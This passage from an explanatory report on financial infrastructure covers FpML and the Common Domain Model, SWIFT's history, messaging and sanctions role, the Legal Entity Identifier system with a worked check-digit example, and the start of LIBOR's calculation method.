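Only 43 organisations answered, 20 of them financial firms and 23 software vendors, clearing houses and similar businesses. Nearly three-quarters of the financial firms made more than a thousand OTC derivative trades a week. The survey is good evidence that FpML had become normal among large, active firms that dealt with ISDA, but it provides little information about companies like the furniture maker. The 95% figure is also not a share of all trades. ISDA opened a new survey in April 2026, with questions about which versions firms use and what stops them from upgrading.

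### The same record, processed differently

Two firms can hold identical records and still handle the trade differently. Suppose the furniture maker repays $4 million of its loan early and the bank agrees to cut the swap's notional amount to $6 million. The furniture maker's system might reduce the amount on the existing trade, while the bank's might close the old trade and open a new one for $6 million. The firms owe each other the same sums either way, but one firm's books now contain one trade and the other's contain two, and someone has to work out why.

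FpML's designers knew about this problem. Their specification requires the parties to use the same vocabulary, interpret the data the same way and follow the same business processes. FpML came to include messages for many of these processes, but each firm still wrote its own software to carry them out, so even routine tasks could differ between firms. ISDA (2025), an announcement with the software company Tokenovate, describes interest rate resets, in which firms update a swap's floating rate, as still largely manual and inconsistent across firms. The end of LIBOR made this worse, because compounding an overnight rate takes more steps than looking up one published number, and firms can do each step differently.

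### The Common Domain Model

ISDA's answer is the Common Domain Model (CDM), a shared model of derivatives trades and the events that change them. ISDA began the project in 2017 and released the first version in June 2018 (ISDA, 2018). FpML mainly describes a trade and the messages about it, whereas the CDM also contains functions that process the trade. For the furniture maker's early repayment, a function would take the $10 million swap and an instruction to end $4 million of it, and return a $6 million swap. If both firms run that function, they get the same result in the same form.

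Firms don't all use the same programming language, so the CDM is written in a specialised language, Rune, from which software generates code in other languages such as Java and Python. ISDA's *A Big Step Towards Efficiency* (2018) compares this to building instructions that give the same result whether the builder reads them in English, French or German.

The CDM doesn't replace FpML. A-Team Insight's *FINOS Puts Common Domain Model (CDM) 7 into Production* says that version 7 has clearer rules for converting FpML confirmations into CDM records. Firms that store trades in their own formats still have to write conversions themselves, and firms that used version 6 have to convert their existing data.

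The International Capital Market Association and the International Securities Lending Association, two other trade bodies, joined ISDA in developing the model for bonds and securities lending. In September 2022 the three appointed FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, to host it, and it became an open-source project there in February 2023. The associations maintain it with JPMorganChase and two technology firms, REGnosys and TradeHeader. FINOS planned version 7 for November 2025 and released it in July 2026.

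FINOS's *From Standards to Impact* describes adoption "at scale", but names few firms that rely on the model. JPMorganChase uses it as its main system for reporting derivatives trades to regulators. BNP Paribas began using the same reporting code for US rules in 2022, and in 2025 Japan Exchange Group was running it alongside its existing system. *The CDM is useful, so why aren't more people using it?* (Jheeta, 2026), published by WatersTechnology in November, reports that the model had struggled with adoption from the start, though its contributors were newly optimistic. A month earlier, Jheeta reported that JPMorganChase was improving the model's niche programming language, which could help more firms to use it.

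A plausible explanation for this pattern of use is that a bank that adopts the CDM for reporting benefits at once, even if its counterparties don't adopt it. It can use a shared reading of the rules instead of paying its own staff to interpret and program each one. A bank that uses the CDM to process early repayments or resets still has to reconcile its books with every counterparty that doesn't, so it gains much less from going first.

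## SWIFT: a message network owned by the banks that use it

FpML's designers left each pair of firms to decide how their trade records would travel. For payment instructions, banks had answered that question more than twenty years earlier by building their own network, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT). It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by the institutions that use it most. It now connects more than 11,500 of them in over 200 countries and territories, according to Swift's *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025). (The organisation now writes its name as Swift.)

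### Payments by Telex

In the 1960s a bank that wanted a foreign bank to pay someone usually sent the instruction by Telex, a network of teleprinters that exchanged typed messages over telephone lines. *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*, a history by Scott and Zachariadis based on archives and interviews, describes how poorly this worked. The lines carried about eight characters a second, and one cross-border payment often took more than ten messages. Senders wrote in free text, so a clerk at the receiving bank had to work out which number was the amount and which was the account before a typist copied the details onto a form.

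Security was manual too. The sender looked up the value and currency of the payment in printed tables and combined the results into a code called a test key. The receiving clerk repeated the calculation to check that nobody had altered the message. Eric Sepkes, who worked at Citibank in London, remembered the process as "incredibly prone to human error". His office sent its typed forms to the floor above through a vacuum tube, and payments once stopped until a chimney sweep cleared a jam in it.

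### The founding, and one bank's rival system

A consortium of six European banks began a "message-switching project" in the late 1960s. By 1971, 68 banks in 11 countries were paying for two feasibility studies, one on the technology and one on the legal form, according to *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012). The banks did not want to rely on public networks, because they worried about security and expected the state telephone companies to charge by volume. Jan Kraa, a Dutch banker, argued that they should own the new network together. On 3 May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT. They put its headquarters in Brussels, which avoided a choice between New York and London.

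A common explanation for SWIFT's founding is that banks feared a proprietary system from Citibank, then called First National City Bank. Citibank had joined the shared project but was also developing its own message format, MARTI (Machine Readable Telegraphic Input). It told its correspondents, the foreign banks for which it handled payments, that after 31 March 1975 it would return any instruction in another format. Renato Polo, an Italian banker, said that to accept was to "make yourself captive to one correspondent".

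The 2012 article describes MARTI before the founding and presents a shared standard as the way out of the deadlock that followed, but the later book, which gives the dates, puts the ultimatum almost two years after the founding. The ultimatum can explain at most about 30 new members, because 239 banks had already joined in 1973 and SWIFT had 270 members by the end of 1975. The book nevertheless credits the ultimatum with a landslide in SWIFT's favour, counting from the 68 banks that had paid for the studies.

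The ultimatum still added to European banks' fear of being dominated by American rivals with private networks, and it probably stopped some SWIFT members from drifting away before the network was ready. First National City behaved much as Katz and Shapiro's model predicts for a firm with a large network, but its customers were other banks, and they had an alternative. It closed MARTI in 1977. SWIFT went live that year with 518 institutions from 22 countries, according to Swift's *Our story*.

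### One payment message, step by step

Suppose that in 2001 the furniture maker owes an Italian sawmill €20,000 for timber. Its bank sends an MT 100, which was then the message type for a customer's transfer. The main part of this invented message looks like this:

```
:20:TIMBER0417
:32A:010605EUR20000,
:50:FURNITURE MAKER LTD
14 MILL LANE
LEEDS
:59:/00345203202
SAWMILL SPA
VIA ROMA 8
PESCARA
:70:INVOICE 5591
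```

The number at the start of each field identifies its contents for the receiving computer. Field 20 is the sender's reference. Field 32A gives the date (5 June 2001), the currency and the amount. Field 50 identifies the customer who is paying, field 59 identifies the customer being paid, and field 70 gives the purpose of the payment. The message then goes through four steps.

1. *Sending.* The bank's system adds a header with the addresses of both banks. The address is a Bank Identifier Code: four letters for the bank, two for the country and two characters for the location, with three more if the sender wants to name a branch. The system also adds an authentication code, which it calculates from the text and a secret key that only the two banks hold.
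2. *Validation.* SWIFT's computers check the message against the rules for its type. If the amount is missing or the date is impossible, SWIFT rejects the message and tells the sender why. Otherwise it sends an acknowledgement.
3. *Delivery.* SWIFT stores the message and forwards it to the Italian bank, immediately if that bank is connected and later if it isn't.
4. *Receipt.* The Italian bank's system recalculates the authentication code. If the result matches, nobody has changed the text on the way, and the system can process the payment without a clerk retyping anything.

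So far no money has moved. SWIFT holds no funds and keeps no accounts for anyone. If the furniture maker's bank has a euro account with the Italian bank, the Italian bank takes €20,000 from that account and credits the sawmill. If it doesn't, the payment has to go through a third bank where both have accounts, which takes more messages.

SWIFT keeps to this role even when it works closely with a payment system. For CHAPS, the UK's system for large payments, SWIFT holds the sender's message and passes a copy to the institution that settles the payment. It releases the original to the receiving bank only after the settling institution confirms that the money has moved. Scott and Zachariadis counted more than 70 payment systems that used this arrangement.

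The speed figures also show the difference between a message and a payment. Swift's *Spotlight on Speed* (2026) reports that half of transactions reach the recipient's bank within 40 seconds and three-quarters within ten minutes. Customers may wait much longer for their money because of delays inside the receiving country.

### Compatibility with Telex

SWIFT's designers deliberately made messages like the one above easy for a Telex clerk to read. In the early years, a bank might have some correspondents on SWIFT and many more still on Telex. Because the two kinds of message looked so similar, the bank's software could write one text and send it over whichever network the recipient used. A bank could therefore join SWIFT before most of its correspondents had, without running two separate operations.

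This made the early years much easier than they might have been for a network that needed many users to be worth joining. By February 1979, SWIFT was carrying more than 120,000 messages a day, and by the end of the 1980s over 2,800 institutions were on the network. Some banks liked the format enough to use it for internal messages too. Sepkes recalled that his bank wrapped its own codes around SWIFT's standard and dropped its separate one.

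The same choice brought some of Telex's weaknesses into the new system. In the example, fields 50 and 59 hold names and addresses as lines of ordinary text, so a computer has no sure way to tell that Pescara is a town. The format of SWIFT's messages for securities trades allowed only 99 field labels, and changes usually took about 18 months to get through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Jamie Shay, a former head of standards at SWIFT, recalled complaints that bankers had designed these messages without properly consulting the brokers and fund managers who made the trades. In 1992, a group of securities firms created their own format, FIX.

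Scott and Zachariadis report a broader criticism, that SWIFT holds back innovation by controlling both the network and the standards. SWIFT does control both, but that is probably only part of the reason for slow innovation. Thousands of banks had built their systems around one format, and, as with the Common Domain Model, a bank gains little by being the first to change.

### The move to ISO 20022

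ISO 20022 is a newer standard for financial messages. Like FpML, it can use XML to label each piece of data, so a payment can give the town, country and postcode in separate fields. SWIFT's members chose it for cross-border payments in 2018, but the start was delayed more than once. In October 2022 the European Central Bank delayed its own move by four months, and SWIFT postponed its start to match, at the request of most of its members, as The Paypers reported.

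The migration began in March 2023. Banks could use either format until 22 November 2025, when SWIFT made ISO 20022 compulsory for payment instructions. Two days later, 97% of instructions were in the new format, and SWIFT was converting the rest automatically. The share had passed 98% by August 2026 (Swift, 2026). According to Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments*, some older message types, used to cancel or investigate payments, will stay until November 2027.

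Those percentages measure the format of the messages and are a poor guide to their content. A bank can send a valid ISO 20022 message with the whole address in free text, much as it did by Telex. In 2023 SWIFT's members decided to stop accepting such addresses from November 2026 and to require at least the town and country in separate fields.

On 27 August 2026, SWIFT postponed this deadline because large parts of the industry in every region were not ready, and promised an update on the new timing by December. Early in the year, it had said that about 65% of payment messages still had unstructured addresses and that the deadline "must be adhered to". *Cross-Border Payments Face Key SWIFT Deadline* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that by April the share was still about 61% for payers' addresses and 63% for payees'. In a March survey of payments professionals in Europe and North America, 44% of banks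 were behind schedule. A fifth of the very largest banks called the deadline unrealistic, compared with 5% of smaller ones. Most banks were spending around $20 million on the change.

SWIFT could enforce the first deadline without harming anyone else because it could convert a late bank's messages itself. It can't do the same for addresses, because a missing town has to come from the paying company, which may store its customers' addresses differently in each of its systems. Pratiksha Pathak of RedCompass Labs, the consultancy that ran the survey, blames banks for treating the migration as a change of message format when it was really about the quality of their data.

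SWIFT's threat to reject payments with bad addresses was also practical only if few banks were late. If most payments would fail the test, rejecting them would hurt the banks that had complied as well.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept dollars, 35 payment instructions worth $951 million. The New York Fed carried out five, totalling $101 million. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, but the money came back after a bank along the route queried a misspelt name. The other four sent $81 million to accounts in the Philippines, and much of that disappeared through casinos. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million later that year. In 2018, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

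The New York Fed held back the other 30 instructions partly by luck. Reuters reported that they named a bank branch on Jupiter Street, near Manila, and that "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. A computer had matched the street name to the company, and this false alarm helped save hundreds of millions of dollars. False alarms normally only create work. Ritchie cites industry estimates that 5% to 10% of payments trigger a sanctions alert that someone has to review by hand, and structured addresses are supposed to reduce that number.

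SWIFT's own network worked as designed. The messages had the right fields and came through Bangladesh Bank's connection with valid credentials. Validation can catch a badly written instruction, but it can't show whether the person sending it works for the bank. The hackers had also planted software on the bank's machines that suppressed the printed confirmations, so the staff did not see what had gone out.

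### The security programme

Until then, SWIFT had largely left its members to protect their own equipment. Later in 2016 it launched the Customer Security Programme, and in 2017 it published 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones. These included separating the machines that connect to SWIFT from the rest of a bank's network and requiring more than a password to log in. Each member had to state by the end of 2017 how far it met the mandatory controls. Its counterparties could ask to see the statement, and SWIFT could report members to their supervisors if they did not file one.

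By the deadline, 89% of customers, which sent more than 99% of SWIFT's messages, had filed a statement on whether they met the controls. This was quick for a network of about 11,000 institutions, but filing did not mean that a bank met every control. A bank could admit in its statement that it did not yet meet one, and because nobody had to check the statements, it could also be wrong about itself. The 11% that had not filed were more than a thousand institutions. Nearly all of them sent few messages, but a thief needs only one badly defended member with a large account at another institution.

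SWIFT later required an independent assessment of each statement, starting in 2021 after the pandemic delayed the planned 2020 start. The assessor can be an outside firm or the bank's own internal audit or risk staff, as long as they are independent of the people responsible for the SWIFT connection. Using its own staff is much cheaper for a small bank than hiring outsiders, but those staff still work for the bank they are assessing.

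### How states came to use the network

Because SWIFT carries most of the world's payment instructions, it is a convenient place to collect them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to demand data from SWIFT's operating centre in the United States, which held copies of messages from all over the world, and used the data to trace the financing of terrorism. The *New York Times* revealed this in June 2006, and Belgium's privacy regulator concluded later that year that SWIFT had broken data protection law.

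Scott and Zachariadis describe how SWIFT responded by storing its data in two zones, one for traffic within Europe and one for transatlantic and global traffic, so that purely European messages no longer enter US jurisdiction. The US can still request European data under an agreement with the European Union in force since 2010, and Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request first.

Governments then began to use SWIFT to cut banks off. In March 2012 the EU prohibited financial messaging services for Iranian banks under sanctions, and SWIFT, as a Belgian company, had to disconnect about 30 of them. Most rejoined in 2016 after Iran's nuclear agreement with the major powers. When the United States left that agreement and restored its sanctions in 2018, SWIFT suspended a number of Iranian banks again. EU law did not require this, and EU governments opposed the American policy. SWIFT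 said it was acting to protect the stability of the wider financial system. Its member banks depend on access to dollars, so it was hard for SWIFT to defy the United States even with the support of European law.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks. It left the largest, Sberbank, connected until June, partly because European countries were still paying for Russian energy. The list has grown since then. In July 2026 the EU agreed to ban transactions with 32 more Russian banks, according to Hromadske's *EU ambassadors agree on 21st sanctions package against Russia*. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026) reports that on 23 November the European Commission proposed extending the ban to about 60 more and removing them all from SWIFT. Member governments still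 have to agree.

### Trust in a central hub

Scott and Zachariadis remark that the world's banks may not have trusted one another, but they all trusted SWIFT. Shared ownership helps to explain this. No single bank controls the network, so no bank has to fear that a rival will read its messages or change the rules to suit itself. Institutions have still fought over who may join, as the French post office, La Poste, did in the 1990s. Shared ownership also protects members only from one another, not from the governments that have legal power over SWIFT. Concentrating the messages in one place makes that power much easier to use, whereas in the Telex era a government that wanted to isolate a bank would have had to deal with each of its correspondent banks.

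Some countries have built alternatives for this reason. Russia's central bank began work on its own message system in 2014, after Western politicians suggested cutting Russian banks off over the annexation of Crimea. China opened a system for payments in its own currency in 2015, though many participants still use SWIFT for messages. Neither comes close to SWIFT's reach. SWIFT grew from about 10,000 institutions in 2013 to more than 11,500 in 2025, so the disconnections have not driven many members away. But membership counts don't measure how much traffic has moved elsewhere, and a bank may well stay on SWIFT and join a second network as insurance.

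The EU's July 2026 package gave it a wider power to ban transactions with a whole country that hosts cryptocurrency platforms used to evade the sanctions on Russia. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *ЄС може відключати від SWIFT країни, через які Росія обходить санкції* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said that such a ban would in effect exclude the country from SWIFT and that the EU had not yet used the power. A bank in such a country could lose its connection because of a platform it had never done business with.

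## The Legal Entity Identifier: a code that regulators made compulsory

SWIFT gives every bank on its network an address, but a bank also needs to identify the companies it deals with, such as the furniture maker. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code of 20 letters and digits that identifies one legal entity, such as a company, fund or government body, anywhere in the world. About 3.1 million entities had an active code in June 2026. The financial industry had tried for years to agree on such a code and failed, and governments took over after the 2008 financial crisis.

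### One company under many names

When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, other firms and their regulators needed to know quickly how much each of them stood to lose. Neither group could accurately assess its exposure to troubled companies during the crisis, according to *Milestone Reached for the Global Initiative to Establish a Legal Entity Identifier* (2012), a notice from the Office of Financial Research, the part of the US Treasury that works on financial data.

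Part of the trouble was that firms' names were recorded inconsistently. The Financial Stability Board's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012) gives the example of one bank that appears in databases as "Morgan", "JP Morgan", "J.P.Morgan", "JPM" and "J.P. Morgan". A computer that matches text may treat these as five different firms. A lender with $20 million at risk under each name has $100 million at risk in total, but a search for "JPM" finds only $20 million. Firms spent large sums tidying their own records, but each did it differently, so nobody could combine the results of two firms.

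Corporate groups made things harder because a creditor needed to know which entity in the group owed it money and how the entities were connected. Lehman's London arm, for example, was legally separate from its New York parent. *Collective Action* (Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed, 2017) traces the same difficulty back to the failure of the American bank Continental Illinois in 1984. Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed were officials from France, Japan and the United States who led the identifier's public oversight committee in its first years, so they have an interest in its success.

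### Why private codes did not spread

Codes for companies already existed, but data vendors owned them. Dun & Bradstreet sold the DUNS number, and Markit sold codes for the companies named in credit default swaps. Each code covered only part of the market. The vendors charged users and restricted sharing, so a bank could use a code internally but could not freely pass it on. Regulators added their own codes. Couillault and colleagues note that one American firm could have a number from the Federal Reserve, another from a securities regulator and a third as an investment adviser.

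In 2001 ISO received a request to explore a common business identifier. The request sat idle for several years, reportedly because ISO could not find a suitable organisation to run the system. Any vendor chosen to run it would have gained a valuable advantage over its competitors. ISO groups returned to the idea in 2009 and considered using SWIFT's bank code, but that effort stalled when it seemed that governments might step in.

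The Financial Stability Board blamed two market failures for the lack of a common identifier. The first is that every firm would prefer its own system to become the common one, since it would then have the least to change. The second is the network effect, which makes a code of little use to the first firm that adopts it. SWIFT's early members could still reach other banks by Telex, but counterparties' systems would not have used an early identifier. Early adopters also had no incentive like the capital saving a bank gained from its first ISDA agreement with enforceable netting.

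Private firms had agreed on a shared code once before, for securities. In the 1960s, couriers in New York carried paper share certificates between firms, and the paperwork became so slow that it delayed new trades. Under pressure from regulators, the big Wall Street firms agreed on the CUSIP code, which American markets still use. This suggests that the industry could agree on a code when pushed.

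### From the G20 to a Swiss foundation

American regulators published a discussion paper in December 2010, but they and their European colleagues concluded that no single country could impose a solution. A worldwide database would be expensive, its host would carry the legal risk, and other governments might not want to depend on it. At the Cannes summit in November 2011, leaders of the G20, the group of the largest advanced and emerging economies, asked the Financial Stability Board for a plan.

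The Board delivered 35 recommendations on 8 June 2012. The financial industry's global trade body welcomed them five days later, saying that the principles were broadly in line with what the industry had asked for (GFMA, 2012). The G20 leaders endorsed the plan on 19 June.

The Board hoped to have the system working independently by March 2013, but this took longer. A treaty would have taken years, so the authorities used a charter that committed them politically but was not legally binding. Fifty of them had agreed to it by January 2013, when the Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC) first met, in Toronto. The board of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which operates the system, held its first meeting in Zurich on 26 June 2014, according to GLEIF's *History of the Global LEI System*.

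Some regulators could not wait that long. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees most American swaps, was preparing reporting rules for the autumn of 2013, and European rules were due a few months later. If the two sides did not accept each other's codes, their databases might count one transatlantic swap twice. The committee discussed the problem in Mexico City in June 2013, but the talks became heated and stalled. The chair called a coffee break, and after talking privately, members agreed to recognise one another's issuers. The first three, one American, one French and one German, were recognised from October 2013.

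### A public committee, a non-profit operator and competing issuers

Compulsion solves both of the market failures that the Financial Stability Board identified. A regulator that requires a code in its reports has chosen the system, and no firm has to worry about being the only one to adopt it. But compulsion also creates captive customers. The Financial Stability Board warned that a supplier in that position could overcharge, neglect the quality of the data or use its access to sell other services. It therefore divided the work among three kinds of body:

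- The *Regulatory Oversight Committee* sets policy in the public interest. The Regulatory Oversight Committee now has more than 65 public authorities as members, plus 19 observers, from over 50 countries.
- *GLEIF* is the non-profit operator. It sets the technical rules, accredits issuers and publishes every record free of charge.
- The *issuers*, formally called Local Operating Units, register entities and check their details. They include stock exchanges, data companies and public bodies, and they compete for customers.

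The committee has no legal status, so it cannot sign contracts or employ anyone. Swiss law also leaves the foundation's decisions to its directors, who could in theory ignore the regulators. Under safeguards that the committee wrote into the foundation's statutes, GLEIF must publish any case in which it does not follow the committee's recommendations, and the Financial Stability Board, as founder, can remove the directors. GLEIF's *Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC)* dates the memorandum that divides duties between the committee and GLEIF to October 2015. If relations broke down completely, the committee could withdraw its recognition, which officials privately called the "nuclear option", and GLEIF would have to hand its systems to a successor.

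GLEIF's contracts require issuers to operate without profit and forbid them to tie the code to other products. Entities pay a fee to register, and anyone can use the data for free. A company can move its code to another issuer at no charge, which matters when an issuer closes. The Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing codes in the spring of 2026, and a newly accredited Croatian agency took over its customers in Croatia.

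Competition among issuers varies widely by country. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) includes a concentration index that rises as a single issuer manages more of a country's codes. Luxembourg scores about 15%, the United States 82% and China 97%. Registrants in the United States and China can still choose another issuer, but few seem to.

### One application, from request to renewal

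If the furniture maker needs a code before it can sign its next swap, it picks any issuer that serves its country and gives that issuer its legal name, registered address, headquarters address and number in the national company register. It must also say whether another company includes it in consolidated accounts, the single set of accounts that a parent publishes for its whole group.

The issuer compares these details with the public register. If everything matches, it marks the record as fully corroborated. By June 2026, issuers had done this for the records of 87.9% of codes. Some entities, such as certain trusts, do not have to appear in a register, and their records carry a label showing that the information comes only from the entity. The issuer then assigns a code and publishes the record, and GLEIF adds it to the global database. The bank can look up the code there and put it in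 its trade records and reports to regulators.

Twelve months later the furniture maker has to renew. The issuer repeats the check against the register, usually faster because it already has most of the data, and sets a new renewal date. If the company has moved or changed its name, the issuer updates the record but keeps the same code. If the company forgets to renew, it keeps its code, but the status changes to "lapsed" until somebody pays for a new check. If the company closes for good, the issuer marks the code as retired.

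### Checking a code by hand

The designers wanted a code that would never have to change, so they put no information about the company into it. A code that included a country or parent company would go out of date when the company moved or changed hands. The first four characters identify the issuer, the next 14 distinguish the entity, and the last two are check digits, which let a computer spot typing errors.

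RapidLEI, a service that registers companies for codes, publishes a list of the issuers' own identifiers. The German issuer WM Datenservice has the code 5299000J2N45DDNE4Y28. To check it, replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. Here J becomes 19, N becomes 23, D becomes 13, E becomes 14 and Y becomes 34, which gives a number of 27 digits:

529900019223451313231443428

A valid code leaves a remainder of 1 when this number is divided by 97. The number is too long for most calculators, but it can be divided in pieces by placing each remainder in front of the next group of digits.

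| Digits used | Number to divide by 97 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| First nine | 529900019 | 77 |
| 77 and the next seven | 772234513 | 53 |
| 53 and the next seven | 531323144 | 18 |
| 18 and the last four | 183428 | 1 |

The issuer chose the last two digits, 28, to make this work. With 00 in their place, the remainder is 70, and 98 − 70 = 28.

If a clerk types 54 instead of 45 in the middle of the code, the remainder becomes 39 and the computer rejects it. The test catches every swap of neighbouring digits and every single wrong digit, because 97 is a prime number and the resulting error is never a multiple of it. It cannot show whether the code belongs to the right company or was ever issued. Roughly one in a hundred made-up codes would pass, so a bank still has to look up the record.

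### What happened when the code became compulsory

No common code existed when the G20 leaders asked for one in 2011. Du Chenne reported in *Regulators Launch Operational Arm of Global LEI System* that there were almost 300,000 codes by mid-2014. By then the CFTC and two European authorities had made the code mandatory, mainly for derivatives. Growth then slowed. Couillault and colleagues counted almost 500,000 codes in February 2017 and complained that some expected mandates had not appeared.

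The next large mandate was much broader. From 3 January 2018, the European Union's trading rules required companies to have a code to keep trading securities, including bonds. LEI Ireland's *Legal Entity Identifier Statistics for the Republic of Ireland* (2026) credits this requirement with significantly speeding up adoption in Ireland. A-Team Insight (2019) reported just over 1.4 million active codes in mid-2019, and GLEIF counted 3,106,013 on 30 June 2026.

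| Period | Codes at the start | Codes at the end | Average increase per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 to February 2017 | 300,000 | 500,000 | about 6,000 |
| February 2017 to mid-2019 | 500,000 | 1.4 million | about 31,000 |
| Mid-2019 to mid-2026 | 1.4 million | 3.1 million | about 20,000 |

The early counts may include some retired codes that the later ones leave out, so the true jump around 2018 may have been larger. There is no control group, but the timing fits a mandate better than a gradual network effect. Issuers added only about 50,000 codes in each of the first two quarters of 2019, roughly half the average pace around the time of the new rules, whereas a network effect would have kept growth accelerating as more firms joined.

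India is a more recent example. *The LEI in Numbers*, by GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026), links 7.1% growth in Indian codes in the second quarter of 2026 to a March order from the Reserve Bank of India, which made the code compulsory for everyone in the financial markets it regulates. But the number of Indian codes had already risen 49.2% in 2025 (Kech, 2026). India now has about 369,000 active codes, more than any other country. Brazil grew by 5.1% in the same quarter, mainly because issuers there were marketing the code, but has only about 4,000.

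### Lapsed codes

An entity that gets a code to satisfy a rule may have little reason to keep its record current. In June 2026, 62% of active codes were in good standing, and the other 38%, about 1.18 million, had lapsed. GLEIF's renewal rate was lower, at 57.1%, presumably because a new code counts as in good standing before it first comes up for renewal.

In April 2026, 60% of codes had lapsed in the United States, 55% in the United Kingdom and 15% in India, according to *LEI renewal* (2026), a guide from LEI Worldwide, which sells renewals. The guide mostly blames forgetfulness: the person who registered the code has left, and the reminders go to an inbox that nobody reads. This surely causes some lapses, but it should happen about equally everywhere, so it doesn't explain the differences between countries. The guide attributes India's lower rate to the central bank, which ties the code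 to companies' continuing dealings with their banks, so that a lapse has immediate consequences.

Elsewhere, a lapsed code may have few consequences. Mondaq's *LEI status requirements* explains that under the EU's rules for derivatives reports, the firm responsible for reporting a new trade needs a current code, but the firm that submits the report on its behalf can have a lapsed one.

Stephan Wolf, GLEIF's first chief executive, told a banking conference in Singapore that critics had misunderstood the problem, because a lapsed code and the data attached to it are still valid (WatersTechnology, *Lapsed LEIs*). He was right about the code, which still identifies the same company, so a bank can still use it to add up what that company owes. His claim about the data is weaker, because nobody has recently checked whether the company's name, address or parent has changed.

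GLEIF also answers that each record shows when an issuer last verified it, and that renewals are rising, although the rate gained only half a percentage point in the second quarter of 2026. It recruits firms that already check customers' identities to help those customers get and keep codes. The latest is the digital identity company eMudhra (Macdonald, 2026, *GLEIF appoints eMudhra Validation Agent to strengthen corporate identity trust*).

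The system has done better at keeping codes unique. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) for June put the rate of duplicate codes below 0.2%. Anyone can challenge a record that looks wrong, and the report's August edition found that around 80% of that month's challenges led to changes. The average quality score in August was 99.99 out of 100, so the score probably misses many of the errors that users notice.

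### Who owns whom

The Financial Stability Board considered ownership data essential, because a bank can't calculate its total exposure to a group without knowing which companies belong to the group. GLEIF began collecting the data in May 2017. Almost every registrant now answers the question about its parent, but 89% say they have none. Another 4% name a parent that has a code, 4% have a parent without one, and 3% say the information is not public.

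Many of the 89% are reporting fully and accurately under the definition in use, which counts a company as a parent only if it consolidates the entity in its accounts. If a family owns the furniture maker, or an investor holds 30% of it, the record shows no parent. The data therefore show which companies are grouped together for accounting, but cannot show who ultimately controls a company.

Peixoto (2026), in *gleif_ownership*, built a network from the complete database of 1 October 2026 and found 170,510 links between an entity and a parent. Only 20,579 of them, about 12%, include the percentage the parent holds. As of June, issuers had fully corroborated only about half of the links to direct parents, and for most of the rest they relied on what the entity told them.

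### Where nothing requires the code

Tesseract Academy's *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026) describes a count made in August 2026 from the public register of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The register covered 981,355 entities and listed an LEI for 773 of them. The count overstates how many entities lack an LEI, because a company can have one that the SEC has never recorded, and about 335,000 American entities have one. It does show that a regulator's own records rarely include the LEI when its rules do not require it. Coverage was also incomplete inside banks in 2017, when every major financial institution had an LEI but many of their subsidiaries did not.

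In the Federal Register's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026), nine US agencies, including the SEC, made the LEI their common standard for identifying entities from 1 October 2026. The rule binds only the agencies, so no company has to report anything new until an agency changes its own requirements. Seven of the nine have two years to adopt data standards for their own reports. They must use the joint standards as far as is feasible, but an agency can keep its existing identification numbers if it decides switching would be too disruptive.

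## LIBOR: a published rate built from members' own reports

An LEI shows the bank who its customer is, but the bank also has to know how much it owes. On the furniture maker's swap, the amount depended on LIBOR (the London Interbank Offered Rate), an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another without collateral. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the UK banks' trade body, ran LIBOR and published it every working day in ten currencies and for fifteen loan periods, from overnight to a year. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), the report of an inquiry led by the regulator Martin Wheatley, estimates that contracts worth at least $300 trillion used it.

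### From sixteen reports to one rate

The BBA chose a panel of banks for each currency, and every bank on the panel reported a figure each morning. From 1998 this was the rate at which the bank could borrow a reasonable amount if it asked other banks for offers just before 11:00. The rate was hypothetical, so a bank had to report one even if it had borrowed nothing that day. The figure came from "submitters", staff on the desk that managed the bank's own borrowing.

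The *Final Notice* (2012) to Barclays from the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, describes the calculation. Until February 2011 the dollar panel had 16 banks. The data company Thomson Reuters dropped the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the other eight.

Suppose the sixteen banks report 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%. Thomson Reuters drops the four lowest and four highest reports, and the other eight average 3.075%. Now suppose the bank that should report 3.11% reports 2.99% instead. Thomson Reuters drops the false figure, but 3.03% is no longer among the four lowest, so it enters the average in place of 3.11%. The average falls to 3.065%. A bank that owes LIBOR on $10 billion for three months saves 0.01% × $10 billion × ¼, or $250,000.

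| Banks that report 2.99% | Reports in the average | Published rate | Gain on $10 billion over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04% to 3.11% | 3.075% | – |
| The bank at 3.11% | 3.03% to 3.10% | 3.065% | $250,000 |
| The banks at 3.10% and 3.11% | 3.02% to 3.09% | 3.055% | $500,000 |
| The four banks from 3.08% to 3.11% | 3.00% to 3.07% | 3.035% | $1,000,000 |

Dropping the highest and lowest reports limits what one bank can do, since a single bank would have gained no more by reporting 0% than it did with 2.99%. It gives much less protection against several banks acting together.

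If LIBOR had been 0.01 percentage points too low for a year, the furniture maker would probably never have noticed. It would have received $1,000 less on its swap but also paid $1,000 less on its loan, as long as the loan followed LIBOR too. The firms that lost money were those without offsetting positions.

### Requests from the trading desks

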